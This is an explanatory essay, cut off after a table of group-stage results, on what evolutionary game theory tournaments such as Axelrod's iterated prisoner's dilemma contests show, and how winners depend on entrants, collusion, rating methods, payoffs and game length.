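# What simulated competitions between value systems can and cannot reveal

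## How does a simulated competition between value systems work?

A simulated competition between value systems is a computer experiment in which agents of different types interact and earn points, and each type becomes more or less common depending on its score. The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how ways of behaving spread through a population when the successful ones leave more copies. Political scientists, biologists and economists have used it for over forty years, mostly to find out how cooperation could arise among self-interested agents. It appeals to designers of AI systems because dispositions that reliably come out ahead may be worth building.

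The competitors in these simulations are usually strategies rather than value systems. A value system is what an agent treats as worth pursuing. A disposition is a broad tendency, such as cooperativeness or aggression. A strategy is a complete rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history of play. A shopkeeper who always gives the right change may care about her customers or may only want them back next week, but her strategy is the same either way. A computer cannot run a value until someone turns it into rules of action, so most studies use strategies to represent whatever the researcher wants to understand. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) lists altruism, moral behaviour, empathy and social norms among the subjects that researchers have approached this way. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* models guilt through strategies that agents copy from one another.

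In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) describes a framework that covers bacteria as well as nations, because players need not be rational or make conscious choices. He assumes that the payoffs already reflect any concern a player has for the other's welfare. The payoffs therefore represent whatever the players value. In his tournaments, every entrant faced the same payoffs, and only their strategies differed.

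### The prisoner's dilemma

The classic experiments use one game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. The definition also requires that mutual cooperation score higher than taking turns exploiting each other, which it does here because alternating between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5.

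In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and remember what happened, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. This makes cooperation possible, unless both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Researchers often avoid this problem by giving every round a fixed chance of being followed by another.

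A simple example has two strategies. Always Defect defects in every round. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average. Two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout and expect 10 × 3 = 30 points each, while two defectors expect 10 × 1 = 10 each. When a defector meets a Tit for Tat player, the defector gets 5 points in the first round and Tit for Tat gets none. Both then defect for an average of nine more rounds, earning 1 point each per round, so the defector expects 14 points in total and Tit for Tat expects 9.

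| Expected score of | against Tit for Tat | against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always Defect | 14 | 10 |

Tit for Tat loses the mixed encounter, 9 to 14, but it can still win the competition because success depends on the average score over all encounters. Suppose agents meet at random and a share q of them play Tit for Tat. A Tit for Tat player then averages 30q + 9(1 − q), or 9 + 21q, while a defector averages 14q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 4q. Tit for Tat therefore has the higher average, and its share grows, when q is above 1/17, a little under 6 per cent. Below that, its share shrinks.

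A lone Tit for Tat player among defectors scores 9 while the defectors score 10, and a lone defector among Tit for Tat players scores 14 while the Tit for Tat players score 30. With only these two strategies in play, both are evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone uses one, the other cannot spread. Which one wins therefore depends on how many players start with each.

The outcome also depends on who meets whom. Axelrod considered a group of Tit for Tat players too small to noticeably affect the defectors' average score, but whose members meet each other more often than they would under random matching. Game theorists call this assortment. If a proportion p of their games are with each other, they average 30p + 9(1 − p), which beats the defectors' 10 when p exceeds 1/21. This threshold is slightly lower than 1/17 because these defectors hardly ever meet a Tit for Tat player and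 collect the 14 points.

### From scores to a population

In a round-robin tournament, every entrant plays every other, and the highest average score wins. To simulate an evolving population, the researcher treats the score as fitness and adds an update rule that uses fitness to determine the next generation. The population then reproduces, mutates, and plays again. Much of the literature uses one of three update rules.

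The simplest is proportional growth:

new share = old share × (own average score ÷ population average score)

If Tit for Tat starts at 10 per cent of the population in the example above, its players average 11.1 points, the defectors average 10.4, and the population as a whole averages 10.47, so its share rises to 10.6 per cent. Each gain makes its players more likely to meet each other, and the share passes one-half in the thirteenth generation and 99 per cent in the twentieth. If Tit for Tat starts at 5 per cent, its share shrinks from the first generation on. The rule involves no chance, so the same starting shares always produce the same result.

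The Moran process lets luck in. It keeps the population at a fixed size, N. At each step the computer picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to fitness, and puts the copy in the place of another agent picked at random. If i agents play Tit for Tat and average a points, while the other N − i average b, the chance that the copied agent plays Tit for Tat is

i × a ÷ (i × a + (N − i) × b)

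With 10 Tit for Tat players among 100 agents and the same averages as before, the chance that the copied agent plays Tit for Tat is 10.6 per cent. For the number of Tit for Tat players to rise, the copy must also replace a defector. At any one step, the chance of a rise is a little over 9.5 per cent and the chance of a fall is about 9 per cent; otherwise an agent replaces one of its own kind and nothing changes. The better strategy therefore has a slight edge but can easily die out. The language of copies and replacements comes from biology, but *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that the same arithmetic describes imitation, in which one agent adopts another's strategy.

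Pairwise imitation makes the copying explicit. The computer picks an agent and a role model, and the agent adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

where the payoff gap is the role model's score minus the agent's own. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) took this formula, the Fermi function, from statistical mechanics. The number β sets how strongly scores matter. At β = 0 the agent copies half the time whatever the scores are. At very large β it copies anyone who did better and nobody who did worse. In the running example the gap is 0.7 points, so at β = 1 a defector who looks at a Tit for Tat player switches with probability 0.67, and a Tit for Tat player who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.33. At β = 0.1 the two figures are 0.52 and 0.48, not far from tossing a coin. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) draws the contrast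 with the Moran process: here the computer compares two payoffs directly, and the agent may decline to copy.

In a very large population chance averages out, and *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008) connects the Moran process and the imitation rules to versions of the replicator equation, the standard mathematical statement of proportional growth. But the rules respond differently when scores are shifted or rescaled. If every agent receives 100 extra points, Tit for Tat under proportional growth rises from 10 per cent to only 10.06 per cent in the first generation, instead of 10.6. Pairwise imitation does not change, because it depends only on score differences. If the researcher records points per round instead of per game, proportional growth does not change, but pairwise imitation at β = 1 behaves as it did before at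 β = 0.1. The number of generations cooperators take to spread through a population can therefore depend on the update rule and on how points are counted.

If nothing new ever enters, a finite population eventually reaches fixation, the point at which one type makes up the whole. In a population of N, a newcomer that is neither better nor worse than the rest has a 1/N chance of reaching fixation, which researchers use as a benchmark. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) discusses the one-third rule, which applies to large populations in which scores only weakly influence copying, and to pairs of strategies that, like Tit for Tat and defection, each do well once common. Under this rule, a single newcomer has a better than 1/N chance of fixation if its type starts to gain ground at a share of the population below one-third. For Tit for Tat that share is 1/17. Under these conditions,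 a lone Tit for Tat player among defectors is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, even though it starts out scoring less than everyone around it. In games where two types can coexist stably, the expected time to fixation grows exponentially with the size of the population, so in practice the mixture stays.

Once every player has the same strategy (fixation), only mutation can change the population, because there is nobody different to imitate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* uses a typical procedure. At each step, the computer picks one player, who with a small probability μ replaces its strategy with a random new one, and otherwise considers imitating a peer. The simulation starts with only unconditional defectors, so any cooperation must first arise through mutation. With mutation, no strategy wins permanently, so it makes sense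 to measure how common each one is over the long run.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod began the founding experiments to find out how to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma well. He thought people who understood the game should supply the strategies, so he invited game theorists to submit computer programs. He received fourteen entries from people in psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology, most of whom had published on game theory. Each program could use the history of the game so far to choose its next move. Axelrod added a fifteenth program, RANDOM, which cooperated half the time, and paired every entry with every other, with RANDOM and with a copy of itself. Each game lasted exactly 200 moves, and he ran the whole round robin five times to make the scores more stable.

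Two programs would each get 600 points if they always cooperated with each other and 200 if they never did. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program entered and won with an average of 504. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, not counting defections in the last couple of moves. The eight nice entries took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, while the best of the others averaged 401.

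This ranking depends on Axelrod's decision to score strategies by total points rather than by the number of opponents beaten. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) counted wins instead, and Tit for Tat, which had none, came last of the fifteen. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered Tit for Tat.) Tit for Tat can never finish ahead of an opponent because it never defects more often than the opponent has. Total points are a reasonable measure if the question is how to do well for oneself, but Tit for Tat would have been eliminated under the rules of most sporting competitions.

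For the second tournament, Axelrod circulated a detailed analysis of the first, invited the original contestants back, and advertised in magazines for users of small computers. He received 62 entries from six countries. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Adding RANDOM made 63 programs. The payoffs stayed the same, but contestants no longer knew how long a game would last. Under the rules, each move had a 0.00346 chance of ending the game. Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair. Only Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat, though anyone could have, and it won again. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won about 63 per cent of re-runs of the surviving code.

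Axelrod then imagined a long series of further tournaments in which each program's numbers in the next generation were proportional to its current numbers times its score. By the fifth generation the eleven lowest-ranked entries had shrunk to half their initial size, and by the fiftieth the bottom third had virtually disappeared. HARRINGTON, the only entry in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs. As these died out its scores fell, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct too. Tit for Tat was by then the most common program and was still growing faster than any other.

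Axelrod called this simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because it only changed the proportions of existing programs and never introduced a new one. *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments*, a Runestone Academy textbook page, notes that people had designed these strategies, so the simulation did not address whether anything like them could arise by mutation.

### From the result to the advice

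Axelrod turned his findings into a chapter of advice for anyone caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In essence, he recommended being nice, provocable, forgiving and clear, and not being envious.

The numerical evidence was strongest for niceness, which separated the high-scoring programs from the low-scoring ones in both tournaments. In the second, all but one of the top fifteen were nice, and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not. Provocability means retaliating promptly when the other side defects without cause. Programs that failed to do so were exploited by entries like TESTER, which defected on the first move to test the opponent's response, switched to cooperating if the opponent retaliated, and otherwise defected every other move.

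Forgiveness helps because it can stop one defection from setting off a long series of retaliations. One entry, JOSS, played Tit for Tat but defected unprovoked about one time in ten. When it faced Tit for Tat, the first such defection led the two programs to retaliate in turn, a second started another round of retaliation, and from move 25 both defected until the end. They finished with 241 and 236 points, when each could have had 600 if both had cooperated throughout. Axelrod argued that clarity matters too, because an opponent who can work out what a program is doing can also see that cooperating will earn more points. Some of the elaborate entries looked so much like RANDOM that nobody had a reason to cooperate with them. He had seen the effects of envy in his own classes, where he told students to collect as many points as they could and ignore their partner's total. They compared totals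 anyway, one defected to get ahead, and both ended up with fewer points.

That advice is good for those tournaments, but it is less clear how far it applies elsewhere, because in Axelrod's own results the right amount of forgiveness changed with the other programs entered. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Axelrod had mailed it to contestants as a sample program, but none of them submitted it. When the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, it came twenty-fourth because TESTER and similar programs exploited its forgiveness.

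A few years later Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, added the missing mutation. He wrote each strategy as a string of seventy letters, C for cooperate and D for defect. Sixty-four letters set the response to each possible history of the previous three rounds, and the other six specified an imaginary history to start the game from. Each run began with twenty random strings, which played against eight programs chosen to represent the second tournament. A string with an average score got one mating, a string one standard deviation above the average got two, and a string one standard deviation below got none. Offspring combined pieces of two parents' strings, with an occasional letter flipped at random. After fifty generations, most of the forty runs had produced strategies very close to Tit for Tat.

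In eleven of the runs, however, the typical strategy did substantially better than Tit for Tat. These strategies broke the first rule of the advice by always defecting on the opening move. They used the reply to tell whether they were facing the one representative they could exploit, and settled into cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod doubted that they would do well elsewhere, because the eight opponents stayed in fixed proportions however badly they scored. If the exploited one had been allowed to dwindle, the exploiters would have declined too, as HARRINGTON did. In ten further runs the evolving strategies played one another. Cooperation collapsed at first, then recovered after ten or twenty generations as strategies that returned cooperation began to do well with one another.

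With the same game and the same payoffs, the same author found that niceness went with success in one setting and was a handicap in another. Rapoport and colleagues conclude that the policy lessons people have drawn from the tournaments may not hold without clear qualification. Re-running the tournaments also can't change the fact that the score measures only how well the players do. Axelrod himself noted that firms that collude to fix prices are cooperating in his sense, at everybody else's expense. Copying the winner may be enough for someone who just wants to score well, but someone deciding what kind of agent to release has to consider other people's interests and a world that may look nothing like the tournament. What would justify building a type of agent because it won?

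## How much does the winner depend on who enters?

A win is a reason to build an agent only if the agent would also have won against other opponents. An average score cannot establish that, because it depends partly on which other agents entered. In a round robin, every opponent has equal weight in an agent's average, even one that picks its moves at random. If one agent withdraws, the others' averages change by different amounts, so their ranking can change even though they play exactly as before.

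### Kingmakers

In Axelrod's first tournament, the strong programs were the eight nice ones, and their games against each other did little to separate them. Whenever two of them met, both scored between 594 and 602 points, where full cooperation earns 600. Nearly all the difference in their totals came from their games against the seven programs that were not nice, especially the programs Graaskamp and Downing, which came ninth and tenth. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) called such programs kingmakers because they do not win but determine which of the strong programs does.

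Tit for Tat scored 597 against both Graaskamp and Downing, almost as much as full cooperation would have earned. The other nice programs scored between 307 and 433 against Graaskamp and between 158 and 601 against Downing. Axelrod explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that Downing estimated how far the opponent's moves depended on its own, and defected against opponents that seemed unresponsive. Tit for Tat responds to every move, so Downing mostly cooperated with it.

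Rapoport and colleagues reprint the full table of scores, so anyone can work out what would have happened without a given program by crossing out its row and column and adding up the remaining scores.

| Total points | All 15 programs | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 7,568 | 6,971 | 6,971 | 6,374 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 7,507 | 7,197 | 6,906 | 6,596 |
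| Nydegger | 7,288 | 6,855 | 7,130 | 6,697 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 7,166 | 6,847 | 6,966 | 6,647 |

Without Graaskamp, Tit for Tat would have lost 597 points and Tideman and Chieruzzi only 310, so Tideman and Chieruzzi would have won. Without Downing, Nydegger would have won. With both removed, Tit for Tat would have come last of the eight nice programs. Removing any one of the other twelve leaves Tit for Tat in first place, so the result was not completely fragile. But adding a second copy of RANDOM would also have changed the winner if it had produced the same scores as the first. Tideman and Chieruzzi scored 573 against RANDOM and Tit for Tat scored 441, so Tideman and Chieruzzi would have led by 8,080 to 8,009.

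Rapoport and colleagues also looked at a tournament among the eight nice programs alone. The Stein and Rapoport program wins with 4,794 points, one more than Tideman and Chieruzzi. Rapoport and colleagues describe Tit for Tat as tied for last, but on the published scores it shares 4,790 points with four others and Grofman is a point behind. These gaps are tiny and come mostly from the last two rounds, so they are a poor basis for recommending a way of life. The two leading programs defect in those rounds, when the opponent has almost no time left to retaliate. Against Tit for Tat, they earn 5 points and then 1, for a total of 600, while Tit for Tat gets 0 and then 1, for a total of 595.

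The advantage of nice programs also depended on who entered, though it looks much more robust than the ranking among them, since niceness separated the top eight programs from the bottom seven. If Tit for Tat had been the only nice program, playing the seven that were not nice and a copy of itself, the same published scores would have put Downing first with 3,664 points, Graaskamp second with 3,604, and Tit for Tat third with 3,378. A nice program scores 600 points against each nice program it plays, and eight of the fifteen programs in 1980 were nice.

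An attempt to re-run the tournament also supports the nice programs as a group more strongly than any one of them. The original code is lost, so the blog post *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (Un peu de math, 2019) used versions of the fifteen programs rebuilt from their written descriptions and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. Grofman won and Tit for Tat came eighth, possibly because the rebuilt programs differ from the originals, and the description of Graaskamp, the program on which the ranking depended, is imprecise. The same eight nice programs still took the top eight places. In a simulation where scores drove population growth, all eight survived and cooperation became almost universal.

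### Inviting more entrants

Deleting programs from a field of fifteen might seem unfair to Tit for Tat, because each one is a large part of the field. Using the larger field of the second tournament, Knight and colleagues asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more submissions. They took 209 strategies from a modern software library and tried every way of adding one, two, three or four of them to the original field, which makes about 78.8 million tournaments. (They played one large tournament with everybody in it and reused the results.)

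| Newcomers | Possible line-ups | Tit for Tat wins | Borufsen wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% | 1.8% |

The newcomers almost never won. Their main effect was to move first place from Tit for Tat to a program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of a run of mutual retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile. Three newcomers make up less than 5 per cent of a field of 66, yet Tit for Tat lost first place with 39 per cent of the possible sets of three. Tit for Tat does better again with four newcomers, and Knight and colleagues do not explain why, so extrapolating from these figures would be unwise. The figures are also not comparable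 with the 63 per cent of re-runs that Tit for Tat won in the original field, because that percentage measures luck with the line-up fixed.

The results change more when all 209 strategies join at once. In this field of 272, computer-trained strategies take eleven of the top thirteen places. The best original entry, Borufsen's program, comes sixteenth. The leaders cooperate with one another but exploit weaker programs. The winner cooperates in about 76 per cent of its moves, compared with 92 per cent for Tit for Tat in the reconstructed original tournament.

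The trained strategies come from Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), who trained them to do well against more than 170 opponents, many from the same library that supplied most of this field. The strategies had in effect already practised against much of the field. They may well be strong players in general, but first place here is weak evidence of that, for the same reason that Tit for Tat's first place was weak evidence in 1980.

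Knight and colleagues give due weight to a reading of these results that is more favourable to Tit for Tat. It is hard to displace as long as the original entrants are the majority, and it keeps first place in most of the enlarged line-ups. When they added a small set of strategies from a later tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, Tit for Tat fell only to fourth, with 2.81 points per round against the winner's 2.83, and the programs above it were also cooperative. Someone who expects to meet a population like Axelrod's has good reason to play Tit for Tat or something close to it.

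It is hard to know when a population is like Axelrod's. The programs in his second tournament cooperated unusually often, in 75 per cent of moves, compared with 62 per cent when the library strategies play only one another. Tit for Tat's first win helped bring about its second because, as Knight and colleagues point out, many entrants knew how well it had done and wrote programs that resembled it or were meant to cooperate with programs like it.

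### Entrants that work together

The entrants described so far influenced the result by accident. In 2004, the organisers of a twentieth-anniversary tournament let researchers submit more than one program each, and a team from the University of Southampton used this rule to influence the result deliberately.

In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe their team of entries, each of which opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. An ordinary member that recognised the team's leader cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, but it defected throughout against strangers. A 200-round game against an ordinary member was therefore worth 1,000 points to the leader and at most 200 to a stranger, not counting the opening moves. Mutual cooperation would have earned each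 player 600.

Press reports such as *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* put the number of Southampton programs at 60. The team's own paper puts it at 112, in four teams of 28, which is just over half of the 223 entries. Under the standard rules, Southampton took the first three places, with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The best program from outside the team scored 100,611.

*Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), the university's announcement, quotes a team member as saying "Our solution beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy." This is true in a sense, but in the league where moves could go wrong, the winning leader played Tit for Tat against everyone outside its team. Rogers and colleagues' own tests show that the leader's advantage came from its followers. They put a leader and four followers into a field of eighteen other programs, with one move in ten going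 wrong. The leader averaged 2.57 points per round, while an ordinary Tit for Tat player in the same field, with the same policy towards strangers but no followers, averaged 2.10.

Selection may not eliminate such a team, even though its followers sacrifice their own scores. In a comment on Crooked Timber's *Iterated PD* (2004), John Quiggin noted that the colluders' average score was apparently low, and that they "won" only because the contest rewarded top places. That objection has force when moves never go wrong, but it fails when errors are frequent, because other programs keep falling into cycles of retaliation while team members keep cooperating with each other despite the errors. In the test just described, the four followers took second to fifth place. When Rogers and colleagues let high scorers multiply until one program had taken over, a member of the team of five still won 94 per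 cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent in an ordinary round robin.

This kind of success depends on how many players a team has. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe their own rival team, for which they submitted more than 10,000 clones. The organisers admitted one. Each clone gives its leader 1,000 points and everyone else 200. Slany and Kienreich calculated that with another 100 clones, their leader would have scored 196,291 points instead of 96,291 without playing any differently, well ahead of Southampton's best at 137,057.

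A ban on teams is hard to enforce. Slany and Kienreich argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding, and evidence of collusion can mislead. In a 2005 league for single programs, they noticed that two of the lowest-scoring entries let the winner exploit them after a particular sequence of moves, which suggested a team. But the same entries also let Slany and Kienreich's own program exploit them, without any arrangement. They concluded that the winner had most likely not colluded either.

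### Ratings that ignore copies

Entrants can also duplicate one another unintentionally. In the second tournament, Axelrod could predict a program's average score from its scores against just five of the 63 entrants. Those five scores accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the averages, and for 96 per cent in a reconstruction by Knight and colleagues. When many entrants test a program in the same way, a plain average counts that test many times.

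Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of this problem. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, then with one entrant of each type, everyone averages 0. Adding a second scissors makes rock the winner, even though rock plays exactly as it did before. Rock beats both scissors, loses to paper and draws with itself, so it averages +1/4. Paper now loses to two scissors and averages −1/4, while each scissors still averages 0.

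*Re-evaluating evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy called Nash averaging, which rates each entrant by its average result against a weighted mixture of entrants that no entrant beats on average. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mixture is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if two people each chose it to play for them, neither could gain by switching. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

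With one entrant of each type, the mixture is a third rock, a third paper and a third scissors. With two scissors, rock and paper still get a third each, and each scissors gets a sixth. Rock now gains 1/6 + 1/6 from the scissors and loses 1/3 to paper, so its rating is still 0. A hundred scissors would make no difference either. The method also handles large numbers of weak entrants, because a program that loses to everybody gets no weight in the mixture, so beating it doesn't raise anyone's rating.

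This property has a longer history in voting theory, where adding a near-identical candidate can change who wins an election. Voting theorists call it independence of clones, a term from a 1987 paper by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. Tideman also co-wrote the program that would have won Axelrod's first tournament if Graaskamp had not entered.

Balduzzi and colleagues themselves describe two drawbacks of Nash averaging. A small change in the scores can abruptly change the mixture, and therefore the ratings. The method also doesn't let users choose how much each opponent counts, and they may have good reasons to care about some more than others. Someone designing an agent to deal with the public, for example, might want common opponents to count for more than rare ones. In that case, a plain average over a realistic population is the right measure, but it is hard to find out what that population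 is.

A more serious limitation here is that Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. In those games, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so picking the most even one does little harm. The prisoner's dilemma isn't zero-sum, because both players can gain at once. In the ten-round example, everyone playing Tit for Tat is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing Always Defect. Against Tit for Tat, Tit for Tat scores 30 and Always Defect scores 14, but against Always Defect, Tit for Tat scores 9 and Always Defect scores 10. The ranking therefore depends on which equilibrium one chooses, and Nash averaging offers no way to choose. In larger games, even finding the equilibria can take an impractical amount of computation.

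Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, offer the first clone-proof rating that works for any number of players and any payoffs. Imagine a referee who draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from a distribution that everyone knows. If no player could do better on average by ignoring the referee and committing in advance to one fixed strategy, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A strategy's rating is what a player would gain by committing to it:

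rating = average of (payoff from always using the strategy − payoff from following the referee)

In equilibrium no rating is above zero. There are usually many equilibrium distributions, so the method picks one where players would lose the most by departing from it. It does this by minimising the highest rating, fixing that value, and repeating the procedure for the remaining strategies. This always yields a single set of ratings, and adding copies of a strategy doesn't change them.

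Marris and colleagues also tried deviation ratings as a measure of fitness. They started with eight random policies for each player and repeatedly replaced the worst-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, selecting by either plain averages or deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium. In a game that was not zero-sum, only deviation ratings did. But deviation ratings did not produce higher average payoffs than plain averages, and the theory gives no reason to expect that they would.

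The running example shows why a designer should not rely on this too heavily. The method rates Tit for Tat and Always Defect as tied. Its referee tells both players to use Tit for Tat one time in 17 and to defect the other 16 times. A player who commits to Tit for Tat loses 1 point (9 instead of 10) in 16 cases out of 17. A player who commits to defecting loses 16 points (14 instead of 30) in one case out of 17. Either way the average loss is 16/17 of a point. So even a rating that copies cannot change at all can give the same score to a strategy whose users earn 30 points each when they meet and one whose users earn 10. Marris and colleagues regard ties as a virtue when each strategy has its own niche, which seems right for rock-paper-scissors, but in this example the tie hides the most important difference between the strategies.

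Equilibrium ratings also have practical limits. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that redundant entries can bias Elo, the chess-style rating that many leaderboards use, and then applies equilibrium ratings to language models. The method can handle tens of thousands of prompts but only tens of models on ordinary hardware, and collecting all the pairwise comparisons is expensive.

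These methods can only reweight the entrants already in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this limit as "garbage in, garbage out." If a tournament contains only rock and paper, paper wins under plain averaging, Nash averaging and deviation ratings, and none of them can reveal that scissors exists. Axelrod's first tournament lacked Tit for Two Tats. A developer who compares five dispositions for an AI system has the same problem on a larger scale, because other people will keep inventing agents for that system to meet after the tournament ends.

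## How much does the winner depend on the rules and the environment?

A developer could not predict the winner just from knowing which agents its system would meet. Someone also has to decide how long the agents interact, what each outcome is worth, how to run the competition and where new types come from, and changing any of these choices can change the winner even with the same entrants.

### Game length

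Tit for Tat can make up for the points it loses to defectors only by cooperating long enough with players like itself. Let w be the chance that another round follows, so that a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. With the standard payoffs, the expected scores are:

| Expected score of | against Tit for Tat | against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 3/(1 − w) | w/(1 − w) |
| Always Defect | 5 + w/(1 − w) | 1/(1 − w) |

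Suppose agents meet at random and a share q of them play Tit for Tat. If w is above 1/3, Tit for Tat has the higher average when

q > (1 − w) ÷ (3w − 1)

At w = 0.9, the formula gives 1/17, as in the ten-round example. At w = 0.75, games last four rounds on average and Tit for Tat needs more than 1/5 of the population. At w = 0.5, games last two rounds on average and the formula gives 1, so no share is enough. A defector then earns an average of 5 + 1 = 6 points against a Tit for Tat player, the same as Tit for Tat players earn against each other.

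A Tit for Tat population must also resist players who defect every other round. Such a player scores 5 and 0 in turn against Tit for Tat, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²), where w is the probability of another round. Tit for Tat players get 3/(1 − w) from each other, which is at least as much when w is 2/3 or more. At w = 0.6, for example, Tit for Tat players earn 7.5 points, a constant defector among them earns 6.5, and an alternating defector earns 7.8. Axelrod proved in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that if neither kind of defector can outscore a population of Tit for Tat players, no other strategy can. With the standard payoffs, Tit for Tat therefore resists all other strategies only if games last at least three rounds on average.

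Strategies with longer memories need much longer games before their ranking settles. Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered every strategy with a given memory and checked how many rounds it took for the winners to stop changing. The winners settled after about 10 rounds for strategies that remembered the opponent's last move, and after about 1,000 for those that remembered two moves. With three moves, some winners were still changing after 30,000 rounds, though Kretz could not rule out errors in the computer's arithmetic as the cause.

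### Payoffs

Kretz also varied the payoffs. His simplest tournament had eight strategies, one for each combination of an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. With C for cooperate and D for defect, listed in that order, Tit for Tat is CCD and Always Defect is DDD. Every strategy played every other and a copy of itself. Those with below-average totals dropped out, and the rest competed again until one remained or all the survivors tied.

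Tit for Tat wins if defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points and the other payoffs are the usual 3, 1 and 0, but Always Defect wins if that defection earns 5 points, the value used in Axelrod's tournaments. Across the 17 sets of payoffs that Kretz tried, Tit for Tat won with eight and Always Defect with nine.

With a payoff of 5 and games of 200 rounds, Tit for Tat scores 3,599 points in the first stage, just below the average of 3,600, and drops out. If it had survived, it would have won, because the defectors would soon have run out of strategies to exploit. With a payoff of 4.9, it does survive and win. Axelrod's payoffs happen to lie exactly where the winner of this small tournament changes, so the result is better evidence that small changes can matter than evidence that defection is the better policy.

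A payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator is also a boundary in a different kind of simulation. In *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) studied sixteen strategies that respond to both players' last moves and occasionally make mistakes. They introduced small numbers of one strategy into a population playing another, recorded which survived, and repeated this with the resulting populations. When the payoff for exploitation was modest, the population always ended up with Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move after scoring 3 or more and otherwise switches. With Axelrod's payoffs, which set it at 5, there was no permanent winner, and almost every strategy could invade some populations and be replaced by other invaders.

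Win-Stay, Lose-Shift alternates between cooperation and defection against Always Defect, so the defector earns 5 for exploitation and 1 for mutual defection in turn. That averages 3, the same as Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players earn from each other. The defector would do worse than they do if exploitation earned less than 5, and better if it earned more.

Rapoport and colleagues also argue that payoffs matter, but they did not re-run Axelrod's tournament with different ones. Besides Kretz's results, they cite a 1960s experiment in which people played seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated between 26.8 and 77.4 per cent of the time. Cooperation was lowest when mutual cooperation earned 1 point and a lone defector gained 50 while the other player lost 50. They conjecture that Tit for Tat might not win a tournament if those 50s became 200s, since one defection could then wipe out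 the gains from a long run of cooperation. This is plausible, but an experiment on how payoffs change people's behaviour does not show which of a fixed set of programs would win.

### Format and scoring

Rapoport and colleagues applied a format common in sports, a group stage followed by a final, to the published scores from Axelrod's first tournament. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, sent the highest scorer in each group to a three-way final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions.

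| Program | Reached the final | Won the event |
|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Tit for Tat | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |

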